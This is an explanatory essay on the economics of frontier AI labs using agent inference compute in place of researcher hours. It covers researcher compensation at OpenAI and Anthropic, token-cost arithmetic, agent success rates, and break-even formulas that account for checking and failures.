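# AI researcher pay and the economics of replacing researchers with inference compute

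## What is being exchanged: research hours and inference compute

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models. Their researchers and engineers devise, test and assemble the improvements that go into each new model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, roughly estimates in its essay *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) that most of these researchers earn around a million dollars a year and a few earn more than ten times that.

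Labs can now use their own models to do some of the work researchers do, such as writing code, starting training runs and reading the results. A lab can get more of this work done by using more computing power. It is therefore choosing between two inputs: labour, whose main costs are salaries and stock, and computing power, whose main costs are chips and electricity.

### What researchers do

A new model results from many small trials. A researcher thinks of a change to the way a model learns, writes the code to try it, trains one small model with the change and another without it, and compares the two. Many changes fail this test, and some that pass stop helping in a larger model or clash with other changes. The remaining changes go into the lab's main training run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an account of how the company's researchers use AI, describes much the same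 process and notes that a failure at any step can hold back the whole process.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offers a first version of the task list needed to find out which parts of this chain AI can take over. It contains more than sixty tasks and is modelled on O\*NET, the database that economists use to break American jobs down into tasks. O\*NET's own entries on computer research are too broad to be of much help here. Epoch AI grouped its tasks into six phases, which OpenAI has since used to classify what its researchers ask of AI. The table follows one idea, a new optimiser, through these phases. An optimiser is the rule by which training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

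| Phase | What it covers | In the trial of a new optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to allocate resources | Choosing this idea over ten others |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Working out the rule, and which comparison would reveal a gain |
| Build | Code and datasets | Writing the optimiser and the code that tests it |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | Launching the runs and restarting those that crash |
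| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, work from outside the lab | Telling a real gain from noise |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Making the case to the team in charge of the main training run |

Each phase contains smaller tasks. "Run", for example, consists of monitoring runs in progress, keeping large clusters of chips healthy, and keeping the service that answers users reliable. Epoch AI split a task wherever its parts seemed likely to be automated at very different times, then rated every task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. At 2, AI speeds up parts of the task while a person directs the work. At 4, AI completes most of the task from a general request and a person supervises. At 5, the task needs little or no human involvement. The ratings are Epoch AI's judgement, which it calls quite subjective. Still, this level of detail matches how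 labs exchange research hours for compute, handing over one task at a time while the researcher keeps the rest of the job.

OpenAI's figures suggest that AI has taken over much more of some phases of research than of others. In January 2026 its researchers used AI mostly for research and infrastructure code. By August that use had grown, as had technical help and the monitoring of runs, while high-level planning remained a minimal fraction. But OpenAI measured use by the volume of text its models wrote, and a decision takes few words, so the figures probably understate any help researchers get with decisions.

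### How a lab buys work from a model

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. Training sets the model's parameters. Inference means running the trained model, which takes in tokens and produces new ones one after another. Each new token requires computation on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), so producing more tokens takes more computation.

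Outside customers who use a model through an application programming interface (API) pay a list price per million tokens, called the API price. It is usually several times higher for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. The API price differs from what the tokens cost the lab that makes the model, because it also has to cover the lab's other expenses and any profit. Labs seldom publish that cost, so public figures for their internal use generally rely on API prices. OpenAI values its researchers' usage this way, and *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, an Epoch AI analysis by Emberson, uses the same valuation.

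A low price per token does not guarantee a cheap result, because models differ in how many tokens they use. Many can now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and the customer pays for those tokens too. A setting called reasoning effort controls how much a model reasons. High effort tends to improve answers to hard questions but multiplies the bill. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Price of Progress* that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks was possible only with more expensive models.

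An agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a GPU cluster. It issues a command, reads the result, and repeats until it finishes or runs out of budget. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) contrasts the short exchanges of a chatbot with agents, which can work alone for minutes or hours.

At each step of the loop, the model typically reads the whole record of the task so far. If an agent takes 200 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens, the record ends at 200,000 tokens, but the model has read about 20 million over the whole task. At a hypothetical price of $5 per million tokens read, that costs about $100. Providers often charge a tenth of the normal price for text the model has recently read, which would reduce the cost to about $11. Estimates of the same agent's cost can therefore differ ninefold depending on whether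 they include this discount.

The common measure of how hard a task an AI agent can finish is the time horizon, which comes from METR, an organisation that measures the capabilities of AI systems. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first estimates how long each of more than a hundred software tasks takes a human expert, mostly by paying skilled people to attempt the tasks. It then runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

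METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the agent runs; agents usually finish several times faster than people when they succeed. The human benchmark is a person new to the project, closer to a freelancer than to a researcher who knows the code. METR put the horizon of GPT-5, which it added to its list in August 2025, at around 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026 it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update on public models, reported that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

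### Two uses for the same chips

Experiment compute is the computing power used for the training runs and tests that researchers use to learn whether an idea works. Inference compute is the computing power used to run a trained model, including one that acts as an agent. An agent that does research uses both, because it generates tokens to think and write code and then needs GPU time to run the code.

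The compute for an agent's experiments can cost much more than its tokens, so the token bill alone can leave out most of the cost of its research. When METR (2026) had agents work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, experiments made up around 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR considers its set-up inefficient, because the agents had constant access to four GPU servers and ran many experiments, so the share would probably be lower in a well-run lab.

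### The argument for the exchange

A researcher paid $1 million a year for 2,000 working hours earns $500 an hour. An agent that spends $100 on tokens to do something that takes that researcher half a day, or about $2,000 of paid time, would then seem a bargain, even at several times the price. The core of the case for replacing research hours with inference compute is that when an hour of someone's time costs hundreds of dollars, even an agent that uses a lot of compute can be cheaper.

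In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord calculates a model's hourly cost by dividing the cost of completing a task at the limit of the model's time horizon by the length of that horizon. For models available in 2025, this and similar calculations gave between 40 cents and $350 an hour, depending on the model and the length of the task, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. The prices behind the highest figures were estimates, and all of these models are now old.

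An hourly rate leaves out failure, and it leaves out the person who has to check the work. Both fit into a short calculation. Let w be the full cost of a researcher's hour, h the hours the researcher would need for the task, c the cost of one attempt by the agent, p the chance that the attempt succeeds, and v the hours the researcher spends on explaining the task and checking the result. If the agent fails, the researcher does the task after all. The expected cost of trying the agent first is c + wv + (1 − p)wh, and the cost of skipping it is wh. Trying the agent first is cheaper when

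c < w(ph − v).

Suppose a task would take a researcher four hours at $500 an hour, and an agent has an even chance of completing it but needs half an hour of the researcher's time for explaining and checking. The right-hand side, which is the most an attempt can cost without losing money on average, is 500 × (0.5 × 4 − 0.5), or $750. An attempt that costs $100 therefore saves $650 on average. If the chance of success is one in four, the ceiling falls to $250. If the chance is even but explaining and checking take two hours, the ceiling is zero, and the agent would not be worth using even if its tokens were free.

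### Where the argument can fail

The calculation assumes that p is reasonably high and that the researcher can recognise a failure quickly, but neither is certain in research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The rate is 79% for checking on training runs, but only about 25% for complex coding work on inference systems. Agents also need more supervision on harder tasks. Among the four-to-eight-hour tasks on which OpenAI's agents succeeded, more than half involved at least one human intervention, and each intervention adds to v.

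Benchmarks tend to overstate how well agents do research, since their tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. In the NanoGPT runs, two older models appeared to make progress, but the gains came from random variation in training time and disappeared when METR reran the final programs. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. That test reflects one organisation's work and standard, but it is closer than a benchmark score to the decision a lab faces.

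Even an agent whose work is as good as a researcher's may add little if the lab has labour to spare but is short of compute for experiments. Once researchers have more ideas ready to test than the chips can run, faster coding only lengthens the queue. Epoch AI's essay on pay describes frontier labs as constrained in this way, and OpenAI calls compute a gating factor that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. The saving is also limited when labour is a small share of a task's cost. If a task takes $2,000 of a researcher's time and a $10,000 experiment, a free and faultless agent cuts the total cost by a sixth.

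Some evidence suggests that a shortage of labour has limited experiments. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, as researchers used agents more. But the company's computing power grew significantly over the same period, and the figures don't show how much each contributed.

The chips that run the agent could instead serve paying customers, run experiments or train the next model. The opportunity cost of the compute is the value of the best of these alternatives. In August 2026, OpenAI confined work on its Astra models to more secure research environments, and over the following week the number of GPUs assigned to one kind of training for those models fell by 59%. About 85% of the freed GPUs went to other models. Because the chips moved between training jobs, we cannot infer from this what an agent's share would be worth, but it does suggest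 that a frontier lab has few idle chips.

### Cheaper for the task, or worth the chips

Whether an agent is cheaper than a person for a given task is a separate question from whether a lab should give the agent the chips, though discussions often merge the two. The calculation above answers the first question, using a wage, a price for compute and an estimate of how often the agent succeeds. METR argues for making this comparison in dollars, including the cost of experiments, because a lab choosing between people and agents is choosing how to spend money.

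To answer the second question, the lab has to compare the agent with everything else the same chips could do, and the answer can differ from the first in either direction. The $100 attempt that saves $650 of a researcher's time is clearly worthwhile on the first comparison. But if the chips could instead run an experiment worth $2,000 to the lab, the lab is better off running the experiment and having the researcher do the task by hand. Conversely, an agent that costs $1,500 for work a researcher would do for $1,000 may still be worth running if the lab cannot hire another such researcher or needs the result by morning.

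## What a frontier researcher costs, and why the pay is so high

The more a researcher's hour costs, the more a lab can afford to spend on an agent that saves that hour. The full cost includes salary, bonus, stock and overheads. Public evidence about it is uneven. Anthropic has published accounts, while figures for OpenAI come mostly from documents that reporters obtained. The largest sums, such as the packages Meta offered in 2025, come from news reports about individual offers.

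### What labs disclose and what the press reports

Anthropic had to disclose its staff costs before it listed its shares in November 2026. It spent $1.7 billion on personnel in the third quarter and ended the quarter with about 5,300 employees. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, calculates this as $106,920 per employee per month, or about $1.28 million a year. The total covers salaries, bonuses, benefits, payroll taxes and stock, according to 杨 (2026) in *Anthropic 人力成本曝光*. Stock was the largest item, at $1.07 billion according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026). Without stock, the average employee cost about $475,000 a year.

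These averages are a little low, because they divide a whole quarter's cost by the headcount on its last day, and Anthropic was growing fast. It had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). If it grew at a steady rate from then on, it averaged about 4,700 employees during the quarter, and each cost about $1.45 million a year.

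*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also booked $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations to charity. Personnel cost excludes these charges. Including them would more than double the cost per employee, but the money goes to charities, and a charge that large may not recur.

The best-known figure for OpenAI is an average of $1.5 million in stock-based compensation per employee in 2025, across about 4,000 staff. Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, cites The Wall Street Journal for it, and Quartz adds that it comes from financial projections shared with investors. The projections are roughly consistent with OpenAI's actual revenue. At $1.5 million each, 4,000 employees would receive $6 billion. Fore also puts stock compensation at 46.2% of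 annual revenue, which is again about $6 billion if revenue was $13.07 billion, the figure Zitron takes from OpenAI's audited accounts in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Zitron doesn't give the stock expense itself, so it remains unconfirmed here.

Reports of Meta's offers are weaker evidence of cost. Epoch AI's essay on superstar pay mentions "alleged" packages of $100 million for top researchers at OpenAI. Kabir mentions a researcher who left Meta one year after being recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion. An offer becomes a cost only if the researcher accepts it, and large packages usually pay out over several years, only if the researcher stays. Someone who leaves after one year has normally collected only part of the total, so dividing the reported total by one year's hours can overstate the hourly cost several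 times over.

Most people at the labs earn far less than this. Fore found that salaries for many OpenAI roles began at just over $200,000, before stock, and that a software engineering internship paid $60 an hour. An investor told Fortune that research scientists at a Series D startup, typically a private company raising its fourth large funding round, can receive stock grants of $2 million to $4 million. Over the common period of four years, such a grant adds $500,000 to $1 million a year. Epoch AI's estimates run from about $50,000 for a postdoc to over $30 million for a superstar. It based its figure for ordinary frontier researchers on Levels.fyi, a site where employees report their own pay, and its figure for superstars on news reports.

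### From a year's pay to an hour's cost

A junior researcher who costs $300,000 a year, perhaps $200,000 in salary and $100,000 in stock and benefits, comes to $150 an hour over a 2,000-hour working year. OpenAI's average of $1.5 million in stock works out to $750 an hour, or $850 with a $200,000 salary added.

| Who | Cost per year | Cost per hour | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior researcher | $300,000 | $150 | Illustrative assumption |
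| Average Anthropic employee, without stock | $475,000 | $240 | Company accounts, third quarter of 2026 |
| Typical frontier researcher | $1 million | $500 | Epoch AI's rough estimate |
| Average Anthropic employee, with stock | $1.28 million | $640 | Company accounts, third quarter of 2026 |
| Average OpenAI employee, stock only | $1.5 million | $750 | Projections for investors, 2025 |
| Superstar researcher | $30 million | $15,000 | Epoch AI's estimate from news reports |

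A researcher who works 60 hours a week costs a third less per hour than these figures imply, but the figures exclude offices, recruiters and other overheads.

Suppose an agent's attempt at a task saves someone an hour and a half on average, after allowing for failures and checking. The attempt is worth making if it costs less than $225 when the junior researcher would otherwise do the work, or less than $960 when Anthropic's average employee would. The limit for the superstar is $22,500, but a lab wouldn't ask a superstar to do a task that a junior researcher can do, so the fair comparison is with the cheapest available person who could do it well.

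### The average, the median and the next hire

A company-wide average also covers salespeople, lawyers and policy staff, who probably earn less than researchers because labs compete hardest for researchers. But a few very large grants can pull the average far above the median. If 50 of OpenAI's 4,000 employees received $40 million each in stock, they would account for $2 billion of the $6 billion, and the other 3,950 would average about $1 million. We don't know how OpenAI divided the stock, so the average could be higher or lower than a typical researcher's pay.

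The cost of hiring one more researcher can differ from the average cost per researcher. A new hire negotiates at today's market rates, while this year's expense includes equity grants from earlier years. The lab may also have to raise other people's pay. If one generous offer leads 1,000 existing researchers to demand and get an extra $10,000 each, the hire adds $10 million to the annual wage bill on top of the new researcher's own pay. Economists call the total increase in the wage bill the marginal cost of labour. A lab choosing between agents and another hire should use this cost, which may be well above the average.

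### What stock costs a lab

Stock made up 63% of Anthropic's personnel cost in the third quarter, so the cost of a researcher's hour depends heavily on how a lab counts stock. Labs often grant restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that vest (become the employee's property) in instalments as long as the employee stays. Accounting rules generally value a grant on the day the lab makes it and spread that value over the vesting period. A $4 million grant that vests over four years appears as an expense of $1 million a year, even if the share price changes afterwards.

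The employee's gain, unlike the recorded expense, depends on the share price. If the price quadruples soon after the grant, the researcher collects $4 million of shares a year while the company still records an expense of $1 million. Anthropic's valuation rose almost sixteenfold in just over a year, from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion (Fortune, 2026). Its share price rose by less, because the company issued new shares to raise money, but someone with a grant from early 2025 would still have received far more than the recorded expense.

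A rising valuation also makes it expensive for rivals to hire people away. After one year, the researcher in this example has three instalments still to come, now worth $12 million, and a rival has to offer about that much just to match the stock they would give up. Some of the very large offers may therefore reflect growth in the value of old stock more than exceptional ability. New recruits are less tied to their employer. Quartz reports that OpenAI dropped a rule that made staff wait six months before their stock began to vest.

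A lab's accounts can lag far behind what it has promised employees. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic had $32.3 billion of expense for restricted stock units that it had not yet recognised, or about $6.1 million per employee. At the third quarter's pace, recognising it all would take more than seven years. Spread over four years, it would come to about $1.5 million a year for each current employee, close to OpenAI's average for 2025. The yearly expense will therefore probably rise steeply. Part of the sum may be for work that employees have already done, because some private companies' units vest only when the company lists its shares, and the company can't recognise the expense until then.

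A lab may still treat a dollar of stock as cheaper than a dollar of cash, because paying in stock lets it keep its cash for chips. The cost falls on existing shareholders, whose share of the company shrinks. Both OpenAI and Anthropic exclude stock compensation from the adjusted results they give investors. An Anthropic employee costs about $240 an hour without stock and $640 with it, so a manager who ignores stock would judge an agent too expensive above $240 an hour instead of $640.

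A lab that can easily sell shares saves less by paying in stock than it seems to, because it could sell the same shares to investors and spend the proceeds on compute. Stock is cheaper than cash only if employees value it more than investors do, and there is some evidence of this at Anthropic. In February 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* described a plan to let staff sell some of their shares. Some investors got fewer shares than they wanted because employees chose to keep theirs until the public listing, according to Inshorts' *Anthropic tender offer falls short as employees hold onto shares*. People who turn down cash for their shares at that price would probably also accept stock in place of a somewhat larger salary. Taxes may also have influenced them, and they might choose differently if the share price fell.

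### How pay changed during 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's stock compensation rose to $2.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Wall Street Journal, as relayed by 金融界 in *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). At that rate, a full year would total $10.4 billion, compared with about $6 billion in 2025. Without a headcount for the same quarter, we can't tell how much of the increase came from higher pay and how much from more staff.

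Anthropic's personnel expenses in the first half of 2026 were $3.15 billion, up 486% from a year earlier. Stock accounted for $1.9 billion of the $2.6 billion increase, and the company attributed the growth in both stock and cash pay to its larger workforce. Personnel expenses in the third quarter were only about 8% above the quarterly average for the first half. The number of staff probably grew by more than that, given the company's earlier growth, so the recorded cost per employee probably fell. Pay itself may not have fallen, because Anthropic still had a large amount of stock expense to record.

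Revenue has grown faster than pay at both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*), so stock compensation was about 26% of revenue, down from 46% in 2025. Anthropic's personnel cost was more than twice its revenue in 2023 and 15% of it in the first nine months of 2026, according to 杨. Staff have therefore become easier to afford even though their total cost has risen, which weakens the financial pressure to replace them.

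### The superstar explanation

A superstar at an AI lab might earn over a hundred times as much as a postdoc. Epoch AI argues in an essay that small differences in ability can produce pay gaps this large, through what the economist Sherwin Rosen called the superstar effect.

The superstar effect occurs when one person's work can reach a large market and greater quantity is a poor substitute for quality. Usain Bolt won the 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics by 0.12 seconds, but got far more reward and attention than the runner-up. A huge audience watched the race, and no number of slower sprinters could have taken Bolt's place.

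AI research seems to meet both conditions. ChatGPT has almost a billion users and runs on a handful of models, so one improvement can reach all of those users. Labs also lack the compute to test every idea, so choosing well is valuable. Epoch AI imagines a lab that can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar gets insights from three of them and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they end up with the same two insights.

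When a lab spends heavily on compute, a researcher who makes it slightly more productive can be very valuable. According to Zitron, OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for research and development in 2025, probably mostly for training models. If one person's judgement made all that computing 1% more productive, the gain would be worth about $106 million a year, so one year's gain would cover a $100 million pay package. But few people influence a lab's whole budget. For someone who directs a hundredth of it, a 1% improvement is worth about $1 million a year, and a 10% improvement about $11 million.

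Competition between labs raises these sums. Epoch AI notes that people often describe the labs as racing to automate much of human labour, a prize that might be worth tens of trillions of dollars a year. If the prize is $10 trillion, raising a lab's chance of winning by one in ten thousand is worth $1 billion. Because this reasoning can justify almost any salary, it is hard to test.

### How well the explanation holds up

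The example of the ten experiments depends on very good researchers all having the same insights. Suppose instead that each has an independent one-in-five chance of learning something from any given experiment. The chance that at least one of two researchers learns something is then 1 − 0.8², or 36%, so together they would get insights from 3.6 of the ten experiments on average, more than the superstar's three. Real researchers probably fall somewhere in between, since they read the same papers but have different experience. The more similar their insights, the more a superstar's edge is worth. Copies of one AI model may have more similar insights than two people do. If so, running many copies would be a worse substitute for a superstar than hiring several good researchers.

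The superstar effect and large differences in ability would both lead a few people to earn far more than everyone else, so pay figures can't separate the two. Epoch AI points out that research may take several skills whose effects multiply. Someone twice as good as the median at choosing ideas, at engineering and at managing large clusters would then be eight times as productive. Epoch AI knows of no good way to measure researcher quality that could show which explanation is right. Top researchers may also earn more because they manage teams, or because they know the results of expensive experiments that rivals haven't run.

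The superstar effect also doesn't explain the high pay of ordinary staff. It can account for a few people earning far more than the rest, but Anthropic's $1.28 million is an average over its whole workforce. A large market doesn't guarantee such pay either. Google's search engine had a very large audience when the company went public in the early 2000s, yet Fore puts its average stock compensation at about $250,000 after adjusting for inflation, a sixth of OpenAI's. Faster growth in valuations and fiercer competition for staff are likely reasons for the difference.

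### What an agent would save

High pay could reflect how much researchers contribute, how scarce they are, or a lab's wish to keep them from a rival. Each explanation implies a different saving from an agent that does part of the job. For example, if an agent takes over 800 of the 2,000 hours worked by a researcher who costs $500 an hour, those 800 hours cost the lab $400,000, but the lab may not save that amount.

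If pay reflects what the researcher adds, and every hour adds about the same, the agent frees time worth $400,000 a year. But much of a top researcher's value may come from a few good decisions about which experiments to run. If the agent takes over only coding and monitoring, the 800 hours it frees are worth the $120,000 a junior researcher would cost at $150 an hour. The researcher could spend the freed time on more of these decisions, but they add little if the lab lacks the compute to act on them.

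If good researchers are scarce, the lab may be unable to hire as many as it wants at $500 an hour. An extra hour of a researcher's time is then worth more than $500 to the lab, and the agent's help is worth more than $400,000. If agents learned the scarce skill itself, pay would probably fall, and the lab would save on every researcher it employs. If agents did only the rest of the job, people with the scarce skill could become more valuable. Along these lines, Epoch AI predicts that people with deep research intuition and management experience will probably earn even more as research becomes a matter of managing many agents.

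The agent doesn't save the lab any money it pays to keep a researcher away from a rival, because the rival would still want the person. Quartz compares the bidding for staff to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. The labs would all save money if they capped pay together, but a lab that did it alone would risk losing staff to the others.

Pay probably reflects a mix of these motives, and the mix likely differs between a superstar and an ordinary engineer. A $1 billion package is hard to explain as payment for hours of work, so using its hourly equivalent to justify spending on agents would be a mistake. For routine coding and monitoring, the cost of a junior or mid-level employee is a much better guide.

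The value of an AI that could do a researcher's whole job also depends on why top researchers earn so much more than others. Epoch AI notes that if they earn a hundred times as much because they are a hundred times better, simulating one of them might speed up research much more than simulating an average one. If the superstar effect accounts for most of the pay gap, the extra gain could be much smaller.

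## What an agent's useful work costs

An agent's bill includes failed attempts, and a researcher spends time explaining and checking every attempt. The researcher's pay is therefore best compared with the full cost of each result the researcher accepts.

### How the bill for a task adds up

An agent rereads its record at every step, so if it takes n steps and adds d tokens at each, it reads about dn²/2 tokens in total. Doubling the steps therefore quadruples the reading. In the earlier example of 200 steps, the reading cost about $11 with the discount for recently read text. If the model wrote 300 of the 1,000 tokens added at each step, at $25 per million, the writing adds $1.50 and brings the total to about $12.50. About $10 of that is for rereading old text, although a reread token costs only a fiftieth as much as a written one.

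Measured costs follow this pattern. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times each on 500 real software problems. The agents used roughly a thousand times as many tokens as a chat about code does. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the study examined more closely, rereading stored text was the largest cost in every phase, from exploring the code to testing the fix. Individual steps became expensive when they brought in new text, for example by opening a file or running tests. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of agents repairing bugs that need changes in several places, found that rereading made up 96% of the text Claude Code read.

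The discount for stored text lasts only as long as the provider keeps the text, and the shortest option that Bai and colleagues describe is five minutes. Research agents often have to wait for experiments, so their stored text can expire between checks. If an agent with a record of 200,000 tokens checks a training run every ten minutes for a day, and the stored text has expired each time, the 144 checks cost $144 at $5 per million tokens. An agent that starts with a summary of 10,000 tokens could do the same checks for about $7.

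The cost of a run is hard to predict. For the same model and the same problem, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Expert estimates of how long a professional developer would need are a weak guide to token use. About 7% of the problems rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. When Bai and colleagues asked the models to predict their own token use, the predictions correlated only weakly or moderately with actual use and were usually too low.

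The price per token can also be a misleading guide to the cost of a task. Claude Opus 4.5 cost 1.67 times as much per input token as Sonnet 4.5, but *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025), a test of proving software correct, found that its average task cost 2.4 times as much. One failed Opus attempt cost more than $500. A cap on spending per attempt would limit such losses but would also stop some runs that were about to succeed.

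Better instructions can make an agent cheaper to run. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that careful specification substantially cuts token use on some coding tasks. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), giving Claude Opus 4.8 a specification reduced the input tokens used per resolved software issue from 517,000 to 389,000. At $5 per million tokens, that saves 64 cents, the cost of about five seconds of a researcher's time at $500 an hour. For tasks this small, writing a careful specification is worth a researcher's time only if it makes the agent more likely to succeed or the result easier to check.

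### API price and the lab's own cost

A lab's own cost per token is roughly the hourly cost of its chips divided by the tokens they produce in an hour. Suppose a server costs $20 an hour to own and run, and generates 10 million tokens an hour when fully busy. A million tokens then costs $2, or $4 if the server is busy only half the time. If the lab charges customers $10 per million tokens, running agents for its own researchers would cost it between a fifth and two fifths of the API price.

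The cost of an agent's tokens to a lab depends on what the server would otherwise have done. If it would have stood idle, the lab pays for little more than the extra electricity. If it would have served customers, the lab gives up $10 in sales for every million tokens its researchers use. The API price is therefore a reasonable estimate for a lab that could sell all its capacity, but too high for one with spare chips.

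A model that a lab hasn't released has no API price, so outsiders have to estimate its cost from the price of a similar model. The same problem can arise with released models. For example, METR estimated the costs of some OpenAI models from the price of an older, more expensive one.

### The cost of one accepted result

The earlier calculation gave the agent one try, after which the researcher did the task by hand. Suppose the researcher instead keeps running the agent until an attempt succeeds. Each attempt costs a + vw, where a is the agent's bill, v the hours of explaining and checking, and w the researcher's hourly cost. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the researcher always needs the first, needs a second with probability 1 − p, a third with probability (1 − p)², and so on. These add up to 1/p attempts on average, so one accepted result costs

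(a + vw)/p.

This is less than wh, the cost of a person who needs h hours, when

a < w(ph − v).

The limit is the same as for a single attempt, because each attempt costs a + vw and has a chance p of saving work worth wh. If the first attempt is worth making, so is a second with the same chance of success.

A task might take a researcher three hours to do, or half an hour to explain to an agent and check. OpenAI's estimate for research tasks of two to four hours gives p = 0.46, so the agent saves 0.46 × 3 = 1.38 hours on average. Subtracting the half hour leaves a net gain of 0.88 hours. A lab can therefore afford up to $660 per attempt if the researcher costs $750 an hour, and up to $132 if the researcher costs $150 an hour.

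The table repeats the calculation with OpenAI's other estimates, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Every row assumes half an hour of a researcher's time. OpenAI gives no length for the last two kinds of work, so those rows assume a length of three hours.

| Task | Success rate | Limit per attempt at $750 an hour | Limit per attempt at $150 an hour |
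|---|---|---|---|
| Three hours, March 2026 | 23% | $143 | $29 |
| Three hours, October 2026 | 46% | $660 | $132 |
| Six hours, March 2026 | 13% | $210 | $42 |
| Six hours, October 2026 | 35% | $1,200 | $240 |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | $1,403 | $281 |
| Writing code that serves models | 25% | $188 | $38 |

The success rate on three-hour tasks doubled between March and October, but the limit rose more than fourfold because explaining and checking still took 30 minutes. The agent saved 41 minutes on average in March, which left 11 after explaining and checking. In October it saved 83 minutes, which left 53. The limits for six-hour tasks are probably too high, because few people could check six hours of work in half an hour. If explaining and checking took an hour and a half, the October limit at $750 an hour would fall from $1,200 to $450.

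When v is larger than ph, the limit is negative at any wage, because a higher wage raises the value of the work saved and the cost of checking in the same proportion. The limit can then be positive only if someone with a lower wage does the checking. If a colleague paid $150 an hour does the checking instead of a researcher paid $750, the limit in the three-hour example rises from $660 to $960.

In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, an expert took 404 minutes on average to do a task, at a cost of $361, and 109 minutes to review a model's version, at a cost of $86. Running GPT-5 cost less than a dollar per task, 474 times cheaper than the expert, but its work beat the expert's only 39% of the time. Including review and repeated attempts, an accepted result cost about $222, which is 1.63 times cheaper than the expert. GPT-4o was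 even cheaper to run but won only 12.5% of the time. Each attempt saved 50 minutes of expert work on average and took 109 minutes to review, so using it would not have saved money at any wage.

These results are for 2025 models on work such as accounting and nursing. The method probably understates the saving, because it counts a model's result as a failure whenever graders preferred the expert's, although they most often judged GPT-5's losing results acceptable. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that reviewers would also get faster with practice.

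The cost of checking makes the gap between API price and internal cost less important. In the three-hour example, an accepted result costs $1,033 when an attempt has an API price of $100, against $2,250 for the researcher working alone. If the same tokens cost the lab only $40, a 60% reduction, the accepted result costs $902, which is 13% less.

### When failures repeat

The formula assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, but Bai and colleagues' results suggest that it often isn't. All eight of their models failed on 100 of the 500 problems, and all eight solved another 230. If each model had an independent, even chance on every problem, we would expect about two problems in each group. Some tasks are beyond current agents, and retrying them wastes money.

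Suppose that an agent can do 60% of three-hour tasks, and succeeds on those 77% of the time. Its overall success rate is still 46%, so if a researcher's time costs $750 an hour, it is worth spending up to $660 on the first attempt. But a failure makes it more likely that the agent can't do the task. A second attempt has only about a 20% chance of success, and is worth at most about $72. It is then better to try once and give the task to a person if the agent fails, unless the researcher can see what went wrong and change the instructions.

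Failed attempts also tend to cost more than successful ones. Bai and colleagues found that the models used more tokens on the problems all of them failed than on those all of them solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi K2. The researchers suggest that agents keep exploring and rereading because they can't reliably recognise a hopeless task. In *Beyond Accuracy*, failed repairs by OpenAI's Codex used 156% more output tokens than successful ones. An estimate of the cost of an agent's useful work will therefore be too low if it includes only successful runs.

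### When failures go unnoticed

The discussion so far assumes that the researcher recognises every failure. To allow for missed failures, *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) proposes dividing the time an agent saves per task by the number of extra undetected errors per task. The result is the most time that dealing with an error can take before the agent stops being worthwhile. For example, an agent that saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks is worthwhile only if dealing with an error later takes less than 600 minutes.

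In the three-hour example, a $100 attempt saves about $1,217 for each accepted result. If one accepted result in twenty contains an error that the researcher wouldn't have made, using the agent saves money only if such an error costs less than about $24,000. A mistake in a plotting script will cost far less than that, but a bug that ruins a $100,000 training run costs about four times as much.

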